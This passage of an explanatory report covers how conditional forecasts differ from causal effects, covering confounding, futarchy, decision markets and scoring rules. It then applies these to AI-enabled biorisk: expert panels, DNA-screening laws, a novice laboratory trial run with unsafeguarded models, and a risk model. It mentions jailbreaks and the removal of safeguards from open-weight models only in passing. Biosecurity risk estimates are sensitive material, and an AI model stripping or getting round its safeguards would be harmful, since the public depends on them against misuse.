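In an invented example, high-danger and low-danger worlds are equally likely, and a law passes in 80% of high-danger worlds and 20% of low-danger ones. The law lowers the chance of harm from 40% to 30% in high-danger worlds and from 10% to 5% in low-danger ones, so it helps in both. Here is how 200 equally likely futures would turn out.

| | Futures with the law | Harm occurs | Futures without the law | Harm occurs |
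|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 80 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| Low danger | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 100 | 16 |

The chance of harm is 25% given the law and 16% given no law. This difference of nine percentage points does not show that the law increases risk, because the danger influences both the decision about the law and the outcome. Statisticians call this confounding.

We can find the law's effect by imagining that a coin toss decides whether it passes. Danger would then be high in half of the futures with the law and half of those without it.

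P(harm | do(law)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%

P(harm | do(no law)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 25%

The "do" marks the probability of harm if someone imposes the law regardless of the danger, as opposed to the probability after learning that it passed. On average, the law lowers the chance of harm by 7.5 points. (The 25% without the law matches the earlier 25% with it only by coincidence.)

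In the 100 futures where the law passed, harm occurred 25 times and would have occurred 34 times without the law, so the law prevented nine cases. Harm occurred in only 16 of the other 100 futures, because most of them were safe to begin with. This 18-point difference in starting danger is larger than the law's nine-point benefit, so the law appears to increase harm. Weaker selection can also mislead. If the same law passed in 64% of high-danger worlds and 36% of low-danger ones, it would appear to have no effect.

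The 25% and 16% are still correct forecasts. An insurer who hears that the law has passed should use the 25%, but someone deciding whether to pass it needs the law's effect. The two forecasts are also the right figures for averaging over whether the law passes, since 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 16% gives 20.5%, the overall chance of harm in the table. The coin-toss figures would wrongly give 21.25%.

Confounding can also make a law look more effective than it is. In the earlier readiness example, the defence was 35 percentage points more likely to be ready with the law than without it. If grid operators who are already well prepared are less likely to lobby against a compulsory drill, part of that gap would exist even if the law had no effect. Similarly, the roughly fivefold gap in catastrophe risk between LEAP's rapid and slow scenarios does not measure the effect of slowing AI down.

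### The dispute over futarchy

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. In a conditional market, traders get their money back if the condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision-makers open one such market for each option and compare the predicted outcomes. He calls the idea "futarchy" when a government uses it.

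The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that these markets estimate conditional probabilities, while decision-makers need to know the effects of their choices. An earlier post, *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), gives an example. A play-money market implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have thought that enforcing the zone would lead to clashes, but they may also have thought that leaders bold enough to declare one would take other risks. Asking only about outcomes after the decision stops the outcome from causing the decision, but it doesn't remove a shared cause such as the leaders' temperament.

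The problem can remain even if the market itself makes the decision. Dynomight tested this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher price when the markets close is flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and traders in the other market get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may reasonably pay more for B, because the trader wins if someone discovers that B always lands heads and gets a refund if someone discovers that it always lands tails, since B's price then collapses and A is flipped instead.

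A short calculation shows how little discovery this takes. Let r be the chance that the truth about B comes out before the market closes, and suppose that B gets flipped unless traders learn that it always lands tails. The bet then stands in all the always-heads cases but only in a share 1 − r of the always-tails ones, so the break-even price is

0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × (1 − r))

The price of B is 59 cents at r = 0, passes 60 cents when r is about 4%, and reaches 74 cents at r = 50%. At 74 cents, the market would choose B over a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the truth stayed hidden, B would be 11 percentage points less likely to land heads than that coin. The bias favours whichever option has more news still to come, so it could favour an untested law over a well-understood one.

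A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran the experiment and promised to reveal B's nature 24 hours before the market closed. Traders soon pushed B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the site's newsletter. The article accepts the result but compares it to gerrymandering, a real fault that careful design can limit. It argues that the example needs exact knowledge of the odds, a scheduled revelation and a market that settles itself. The calculation above suggests that a modest chance of a revelation is enough, so it needn't be scheduled.

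Hanson agreed in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the coin prices are biased. He attributed the bias to information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. He proposed opening a market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with "wait" among the options, so that no news can arrive between the pricing and the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argued more generally that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information missing from the prices. He therefore recommended that decision-makers reveal what they know or trade in the market themselves.

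So8res, commenting on Dynomight's post, gave a different defence. A trader whose own purchase pushes B's price above A's can't treat B's selection as a sign that somebody else has found good news, so they should buy only if they believe B is better. On this view, prices for unlikely options are unreliable, but the top-ranked option can still be the right one. Dynomight accepted the reasoning for a trader who knows they will be the last to bid, but worried that everyone would then wait until the final second. The defence also depends on one trader being able to tip the decision, which is rarely possible when the decision is about a law.

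Hanson's conditions would seldom hold for laws on AI. Legislators see classified briefings that traders don't, vote on a timetable that keeps moving, and haven't promised to base their votes on market prices. Both sides would therefore expect bias in an ordinary question such as "if Congress passes this bill, will there be a major AI incident by 2030?" Whether the flaw is fundamental or minor thus matters less for these laws than the dispute suggests.

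### Why honest forecasts need some randomness

Forecasters who can influence a decision also have a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays people for improving on the previous forecast, so the expert can earn money only on A. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert expects a profit.

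Chen and colleagues proved that a market can make honesty strictly the best policy for each forecast only if every option keeps some chance of being selected, whatever the forecasts are. Suppose the manager will never hire B, and two forecasters disagree only about how well B would do. Nobody will observe how B would have done, so both forecasters expect the same payment from any given report. For honesty to be strictly best, the optimist would have to expect more from the optimistic report than from the pessimistic one, and the pessimist would have to expect less, which is impossible when their expected payments are the same.

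If every option has some chance of being chosen, the market can restore experts' incentive to forecast honestly by dividing each payment by the probability of the option chosen. An option with a 5% chance then pays 20 times as much in the 5% of cases where it is chosen, so experts have no reason to steer the choice.

This has two drawbacks for a policymaker. If a regulator thinks the law in the first example is right but leaves its adoption partly to chance, each random rejection raises the chance of harm by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The table assumes that a market with ordinary payments would cost at most $10,000.

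| Chance of rejecting the law | Payments multiplied by | Largest possible cost | Average added chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $50,000 | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 20 | $200,000 | 0.38 points |
| 1% | 100 | $1 million | 0.08 points |

The regulator can make the average added harm small, but only by accepting a larger worst-case bill. Politics may be the harder obstacle, because a minister would have to reject a law they believed in on the basis of a random draw, and then defend that decision if people got hurt. Chen and colleagues themselves wrote that randomising in this way is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager who wants the faster developer.

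Researchers have tried to avoid the requirement. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, showed that a decision-maker can ask one expert for a recommendation and always follow it, with payments that make the best recommendation the most profitable. But this method doesn't combine many people's knowledge, as a market does. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) found that a fixed rule can work under some conditions if people report simultaneously, because nobody then knows which option the combined reports will favour. In the simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most software agents learned to report much as they did under a random rule even when the best-looking option was always chosen, though some learned to under-report selectively. This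 is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about people with money at stake, who may find profitable lies that the agents missed.

Respondents on survey panels mostly have no incentive to lie, since one respondent can hardly change whether a law passes. But their honest answers are still conditional probabilities, not estimates of the law's effect, even when the vote is uncertain. In the first example, the law could pass or fail in both kinds of world, and the comparison still had the wrong sign. For the comparison to give the law's effect, the chance events that decide the vote have to be unrelated to the danger.

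### Lotteries and close votes

Market prices can estimate a decision's effects even if the decision-maker randomises only occasionally. Dynomight suggested rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss settles the decision. Otherwise, traders get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely, perhaps after looking at the prices. Because traders are refunded 95% of the time, the stakes have to be large for them to bother.

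Hanson's less demanding version is to reject at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. He thought this would give good estimates of what happens without the change. A reader replied that the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and the first example supports this. Of the 100 futures where the law passes, random rejection would block five, typically four high-danger and one low-danger. Mixing these five with the 100 ordinary rejections raises the chance of harm without the law only from 16% to 16.9%. Among the random rejections alone, it is 34%. Subtracting the 25% chance of harm under the law gives the correct nine-point benefit in futures where legislators want the law.

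National parliaments are unlikely to decide at random whether to adopt AI safety laws. They could more plausibly randomise part of a law, such as which companies are audited first. But comparing audited companies with those still waiting misses any effect on the whole industry, and it will understate the benefit of audits if the waiting companies tighten their procedures in anticipation.

Small accidents may decide a close vote, so its outcome can be partly random even without a lottery. Hanson has therefore suggested election markets in which bets stand only if the result is nearly even. For laws, forecasters would estimate the harm if a bill passes by one or two votes and the harm if it fails by one or two. The danger before the vote should be similar in both cases, so a difference between the estimates would be better evidence of the law's effect.

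Dynomight pointed out that the closeness of a vote can itself affect the outcome, as when a narrow defeat leads a losing candidate's supporters to riot. A law that passes by one vote may also get less money for enforcement or face early repeal. Party leaders count votes beforehand and can delay a bill they expect to lose, so bills that narrowly pass may differ from those that narrowly fail. Even if they don't, the estimate covers only laws that divide a legislature evenly. It is little evidence about the effect of a law passed by a landslide after a disaster. The method also voids 90% of the forecasts if only one vote in ten is close enough to count.

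### Asking for the effect directly

A survey can ask, "What would the chance of harm be if a coin toss imposed this law?" A forecaster who understood the first example would answer 17.5% with the law and 25% without it. To answer, people also have to explain how they think the law works, which a conditional question doesn't require.

A forecast of a law's effect can't be checked against an outcome, because nobody observes the same world with the law and without it. The Brier and logarithmic scores therefore don't apply. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) offers a substitute that scores each forecaster against a later one who has more information. Honest reporting then earns the best score, provided that the later forecaster is also honest and has seen enough evidence. But this method rewards people for predicting better-informed opinion, so if everyone shares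 a mistaken theory about what audits do, they will agree with each other and score well.

### Conditioning on the state of the world before the decision

Forecasters can also give separate estimates for each level of danger just before the vote. In the first example, they would give 30% with the law and 40% without it if the danger is high, and 5% with the law and 10% without it if the danger is low. Each comparison shows the law's true effect at that level of danger. Averaging the two pairs, weighted by how common each level of danger is, gives the 17.5% with the law and 25% without it.

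In practice, a question has to name a measurable sign of danger, such as an AI system's score on a hacking test. Suppose the score is a poor measure of the danger in some futures, but legislators respond to the real danger because they have information the test doesn't capture.

| How often the test is right | Reading | Harm if the law passes | Harm if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | High | 30% | 40% |
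| Always | Low | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | High | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| 90% | Low | 12.7% | 10.8% |
| 80% | High | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| 80% | Low | 17.5% | 11.8% |

With a test that is right 80% of the time, the law still looks harmful whether the reading is high or low. At 90%, the law looks slightly helpful after a high reading and slightly harmful after a low one. A control for danger that looks reasonable can therefore leave most of the bias.

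Forecasters who are unsure of the danger because the test is inaccurate can still estimate the law's effect correctly, provided legislators rely on that test alone. With the 80% test, the chance of harm after a high reading would then be 25% with the law and 34% without it, and the difference is the law's correct effect for that group. This is why Hanson advises publishing what decision-makers know.

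Controlling for something that happens after a law passes can also hide the law's benefit. If the law works by preventing small incidents that lead to large ones, a question that holds the number of small incidents fixed will miss that effect. Dynomight, who is sceptical of statistical controls in general, noted that the question has to include the factors that influence both the decision and the outcome, and leave out the consequences of either. For an AI law, these factors might include recent accidents, the state of the defences, public opinion and the competence of the government, but there is no agreed list.

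### Causal questions for automated forecasters

People tire of long lists of controls, but software can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has reported on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute. They weren't enthusiastic about just telling an AI forecaster to answer the causal question instead of the conditional one, but they pointed out that a causal forecast can be built from many conditional ones. The AI would estimate the outcome for each combination of background factors, and the user would compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but would add only somewhat to the cost of using an AI forecaster. Alexander wrote that at least one company already tries something like this, and that no study has measured how well it works.

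The extra computing power lets an AI forecaster hold more factors fixed, but doesn't help it choose the right ones. If it has no information about a classified briefing, for example, it can't hold the briefing's contents fixed. It may also be unreliable on each of the conditional questions it combines, given how AI systems did in the institute's earlier test.

To check causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which gives them the true effect to compare with the AI's estimate. They can also test whether an AI forecaster answers differently depending on whether the player's situation prompted the decision or the experimenter imposed it. Alexander acknowledged that the real world is harder to forecast than the game. He hopes the drop in accuracy from ordinary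 to conditional to causal questions will be similar in both, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

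## A case from biosecurity: capability, safeguards, a screening law and a trial

Researchers cannot replay the real world as they can a saved game of Freeciv. In biosecurity, however, forecasters have estimated the danger from an AI capability and the value of the defences against it, and a randomised trial has since measured part of that capability in a laboratory.

### An expert panel on epidemics in 2028

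Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, reached certain levels of skill.

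The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. Participants then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of capability in the first quarter of 2026. The experts' median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

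Someone who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition held could give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is 0.3%. A 5% chance would imply a risk of about 0.24% without the condition. Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, so a low chance for early 2026 fits their other answers.

For the questions about defences, experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, or 0.4% with a package of defences in place. Oddly, the 1.25% is below the 1.5% for the test, though the ability to make a virus seems much more alarming than a good test score. Medians from 46 people are noisy, so the difference may mean nothing, but the experts evidently didn't find the laboratory skill much more worrying.

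Short accounts of the study describe the package as safeguards against jailbreaks (tricks that get an AI system to ignore its restrictions) plus a legal duty to screen DNA orders. But it also included closed model weights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the package has three parts:

- The most advanced models have to be proprietary, with closed weights.
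- Developers protect them against jailbreaks.
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The first part matters because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and no worldwide rule forbids releasing such models. The 0.4% forecast therefore doesn't apply to a world that only adds a screening law to today's practices.

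### Reading the difference between medians

Going by the medians, the package would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds. But the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median of the reductions that individual experts expect. Here are five invented experts whose medians match the study's.

| Expert | Risk without the package | Risk with it | Reduction in points |
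|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0 |
| B | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0 |
| C | 1.25% | 0.20% | 1.05 |
| D | 2.00% | 1.90% | 0.10 |
| E | 5.00% | 4.80% | 0.20 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.10 |

Four of the five experts think the package does little or nothing, yet the median falls by 0.85 points. The middle expert changes from C to B, so the comparison is between two people's views. The median may also hardly change even when most experts expect a large benefit. To find out what experts think a defence achieves, a researcher should calculate each expert's own reduction and then take the median of those reductions.

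The average in the table falls only from 1.79% to 1.52%, because D and E, whose forecasts account for most of it, expect little help. A government that cares about expected deaths might reasonably give such pessimists more weight than a median does.

### Whether the screening law will exist in time

The forecast is for 2028, so the law has to be in force by then and cover the relevant sellers. The rules at the end of 2026 were as follows.

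| Place | Who would have to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Issued 5 November 2026, full force in October 2027 |
| United States, bills in Congress | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | Pending |
| European Union, Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025 |
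| United Kingdom | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Published in 2024 |
| New Zealand | Private suppliers | Bill stalled |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that campaigns for wider screening, describes the American policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded laboratories must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will test the screening software. Laboratories that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

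The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI points out that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use.

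*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. It argues that a US screening requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers. An attacker could still order from suppliers that don't comply.

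Two bills would extend the duty beyond federally funded science. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027, with binding rules within a year. Even on that hopeful timetable, the rules might not arrive until 2028.

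The executive branch's record suggests adding some delay. President Trump ordered a new screening policy in May 2025, and the White House issued it 18 months later, 15 months past the deadline. It will not be in full force until 29 months after the order.

In Europe, the proposed Biotech Act would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins report that adoption is expected in 2027. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that full negotiations between the EU institutions had not begun by about June 2026. On 7 October, a committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the proposal, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). National governments agreed a position on EU biotechnology measures in June, but it concerned a companion directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and organ transplants, according to National Law Review's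 *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026). Anyone using headlines to resolve a forecast about the screening law could easily count that agreement by mistake.

If AI does let half of non-experts make influenza, and the whole package has an invented 20% chance of being in place, weighting the panel's two figures as before gives a risk of

0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 1.08%

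That figure is slightly too high if partial measures, such as the American policy, have some effect on their own, but it is still much closer to 1.25% than to the encouraging 0.4%.

### A condition that came true early

The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a baselining study, which measures human performance for comparison with AI. As of April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most survey participants had expected this to take more than five years, but it took months. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another level in the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

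Once a condition is true, its probability is 100% and the other branch drops out of the average. A forecaster who learned nothing else should therefore have raised their overall estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. The 1.5% forecast can also no longer become void. It can be checked against the events of 2028, though one year provides very little evidence about a risk this small.

In practice, forecasters learn more than whether the condition is true. Suppose someone thought that if AI passed the test, there was a 60% chance that it could also give novices real help in a laboratory. They put the risk at 2.3% with such help and 0.3% without it, so their forecast if AI passed the test was 0.6 × 2.3% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.5%. If AI passes the test but other evidence leads them to lower the 60% to 20%, their estimate falls to 0.7%. The original forecast was reasonable and its condition is true, but 1.5% is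 no longer the right number to use.

A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't raise their estimates to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had matched the virologists. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, and three quarters of respondents gave 1% or less. The question was slightly broader than the earlier one because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimates.

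The two panels had different mixes of people, and some of the 77 may not have known about the test result. They may also have doubted that success on a written test would help anyone do laboratory work. But if the original panel shared this doubt, it is hard to see why the test result raised its median fivefold. People may also react more strongly to an alarming result in a hypothetical question than to the same result once it has happened.

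### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested the doubt about laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much AI could help novices without those safeguards.

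Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the trial couldn't rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chances or cuts them to a quarter.

Other results were a little more favourable to AI. Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks, including one core task where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success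 in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Participants in both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. AI was good at step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but it often made mistakes when a task required exact genetic sequences and materials. During the study, the AI group became less convinced that the models had helped them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

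AI had met one of the panel's conditions by matching top virologists on the written test, but nothing in the trial came close to meeting another condition, which was that half of non-experts could synthesise influenza.

### What forecasters expected, and how they revised

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and their colleagues asked the 77 forecasters to predict how many people in each group would complete the core tasks. The last column shows the ratio of the two medians.

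| Group | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Superforecasters came closest on both rates, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Virologists badly overestimated how well novices would do, but they may have had the best idea of how much AI would help. They expected the smallest proportional benefit, a ratio of 1.3, which is almost exactly what Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks using a pooled model.

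Chance could explain the error in the forecasts for the internet-only group, but the forecasts for the AI group were wrong. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, as the median forecaster predicted, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about one time in eleven. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, four or fewer among 77 would happen about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would happen only about once in 280.

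The researchers also asked how the outbreak forecast would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got particular results.

| Trial result | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical repeat, 5% succeed | 0.3% |
| Hypothetical repeat, 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Hypothetical repeat, 50% succeed | 1.3% |
| Actual trial, 5.2% succeeded with AI | 0.2% |

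A fivefold increase in novices' success would thus roughly double the risk. That seems plausible, because making a virus is only one obstacle and most people who could make one would never want to hurt anyone.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 saw the real results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, slightly below the 0.3% median forecasters had given earlier for a 5% result. But that earlier forecast was for a hypothetical trial of newer models, and a poor result from those would not mean the same thing as a poor result from mid-2025 models.

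Given the result they had expected, the forecasters lowered their risk estimates by less than their own answers implied. Someone who predicted 27% success, and who thought 25% success would mean a 0.7% risk, should have started with an estimate near 0.7% and cut it by more than half on learning the result. The median estimate instead started at 0.3% and fell by a third. Because these figures are medians, every individual could still have been consistent.

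We can't infer much from the fall itself. A footnote in Parry and colleagues' paper implies that the starting median was 0.2% for all 77 forecasters and 0.3% only for the 65 who returned, although the main text gives 0.3% for everyone. The choice of sample may therefore affect the median as much as the trial did. Forecasters also saw each other's forecasts before answering again, which probably helped narrow the range of answers.

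### From a trial result to an annual risk

The panels gave their outbreak estimates as single judgements. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, instead builds an estimate from six parameters. The model covers only "lone wolf" attacks, by individuals or very small groups. Its parameters are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

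In the model, about 89,000 people could currently make a virus. Each of them has, on average, about a 1 in 12 million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in five starts an epidemic.

89,000 × (1 / 12,000,000) × 0.2 ≈ 0.15% a year

If AI enables another 10% of science graduates to synthesise viruses like influenza and also helps with planning an attack, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The annual risk rises only about sevenfold, to 1.0%, because most of the newcomers have less training in biology and Righetti assumes such people are less likely to try.

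Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median annual estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives these numbers as the author's conclusion, but the report gives 0.15% and 1.0%. The difference is small next to the uncertainty, since Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%.

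These increases are similar in size to the expert panel's rise from 0.3% to 1.25%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The panel's question covered every kind of human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, and was conditional on half of non-experts being able to make influenza. The estimates also aren't independent, because Righetti co-wrote the panel study and the novice trial, and his report used data from a forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run.

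A model like this makes it easier to see how much a defence has to achieve. The expert panel's medians imply that the full package removes about 68% of the risk. If it did the same in Righetti's model, the annual risk would fall from 1.0% to about 0.3%, still twice the starting level of 0.15%. To return to that level, the defences would have to prevent about 85% of epidemics that would otherwise happen.

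A trial can also check the model's condition, because Righetti defines the laboratory part as a randomised trial finding a gain of 10 percentage points. In Active Site's trial, the AI group did 1.4 points worse, with a rough 95% interval from 9 points worse to 6 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the threshold, although the trial mostly tested undergraduates on stand-in tasks, not graduates on influenza.

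Newer models may do better. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the rate without AI stayed at 6.6%, a 10-point gain would require about 17% of novices with AI to complete them, and three quarters of the forecasters expected no more than 15% in 2030. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so these forecasts remain untested.

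## Scoring a forecast whose condition may never be met

The forecasts about a 2026 repeat of the novice trial can be scored only if somebody runs it. The usual rule is to score a conditional forecast if its condition is met and otherwise void it, so that it counts neither for nor against the forecaster.

### Paired questions

Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs, one for each outcome of the condition. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the condition is that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reaches 5% of the market by March 2024. Forecasters on the site estimated how likely the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, was to fall below $1 trillion by 2025. They gave this a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't.

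| Bing reaches 5% | Alphabet falls below $1 trillion | Forecast that counts | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 56% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Yes | No | 56% | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| No | Yes | 44% | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| No | No | 44% | 0.19 | 0.58 |

A pair of conditional questions always produces a score, whereas a single one may not. But if Bing stays below 5%, nobody will learn whether 56% was a good forecast, even if that was the number people wanted. Metaculus also points out that two forecasters can agree about Bing and about Alphabet but disagree about how the two are connected. Their paired answers reveal that disagreement.

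### The link to joint forecasts

Under the logarithmic rule, voiding gives the same result as scoring a forecast of the condition and the outcome together. A joint probability is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B|A)

In the power-grid example at the start of this report, the capability had a 40% chance of arriving, and the defence had a 30% chance of being ready if the capability arrived.

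| What happens | Joint probability | Joint penalty | Penalty for the forecast of A | Penalty for the conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12% | 2.120 | 0.916 | 1.204 |
| A without B | 28% | 1.273 | 0.916 | 0.357 |
| No A | 60% | 0.511 | 0.511 | Void |

In every row, the last two columns add up to the joint penalty. A tournament can therefore score the condition as an ordinary question, void the conditional question if the condition fails, and get the same total penalty as it would by scoring the joint forecast.

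Separate penalties also show how well a forecaster did on each part of the forecast. Suppose a second forecaster gives the capability a 15% chance and the defence an 80% chance if the capability arrives. The joint probability is 12%, the same as the first forecaster's, so if both events happen, both forecasters get a joint penalty of 2.120. But the second forecaster did much worse than the first on the capability (a penalty of 1.897) and much better on the defence (0.223).

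Voiding also works with the Brier score, but the scores for the two parts don't add up to the score for the whole. If A and B both happen, the squared error of the 12% forecast is 0.77, while the squared errors of the two separate forecasts add up to 0.85.

### When honest reporting stays optimal

Let q be the forecaster's true belief about B if A happens, and r the number they report. With the Brier score, their expected penalty is

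P(A) × [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)]

As long as the reported forecast r can't change the condition's probability, P(A), the forecaster's best choice is to report q, the conditional probability they actually believe. The same argument works for any proper scoring rule. If the condition is impossible, every forecast does equally well.

The incentive to forecast carefully gets weaker as the condition gets less likely. Someone who believes the probability is 30% but carelessly reports 50% adds 0.04 to their expected penalty if the condition is certain to be met, but only 0.002 if it has a 5% chance of being met. Forecasters therefore have little reason to spend a day on a question that will probably be void.

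Honest reporting stops being the best strategy when the forecast can influence whether the condition is met. Suppose the company that built the power-grid AI reads the forecasts before deciding whether to enter the public test. If the forecaster honestly reports that the grid operators have a 30% chance of being ready, the AI has a 40% chance of taking the test and passing. If the forecaster reports 5%, the company becomes less willing to enter, and the AI's chance falls to 10%.

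| Report | Chance that the condition happens | Penalty expected if it does | Overall expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
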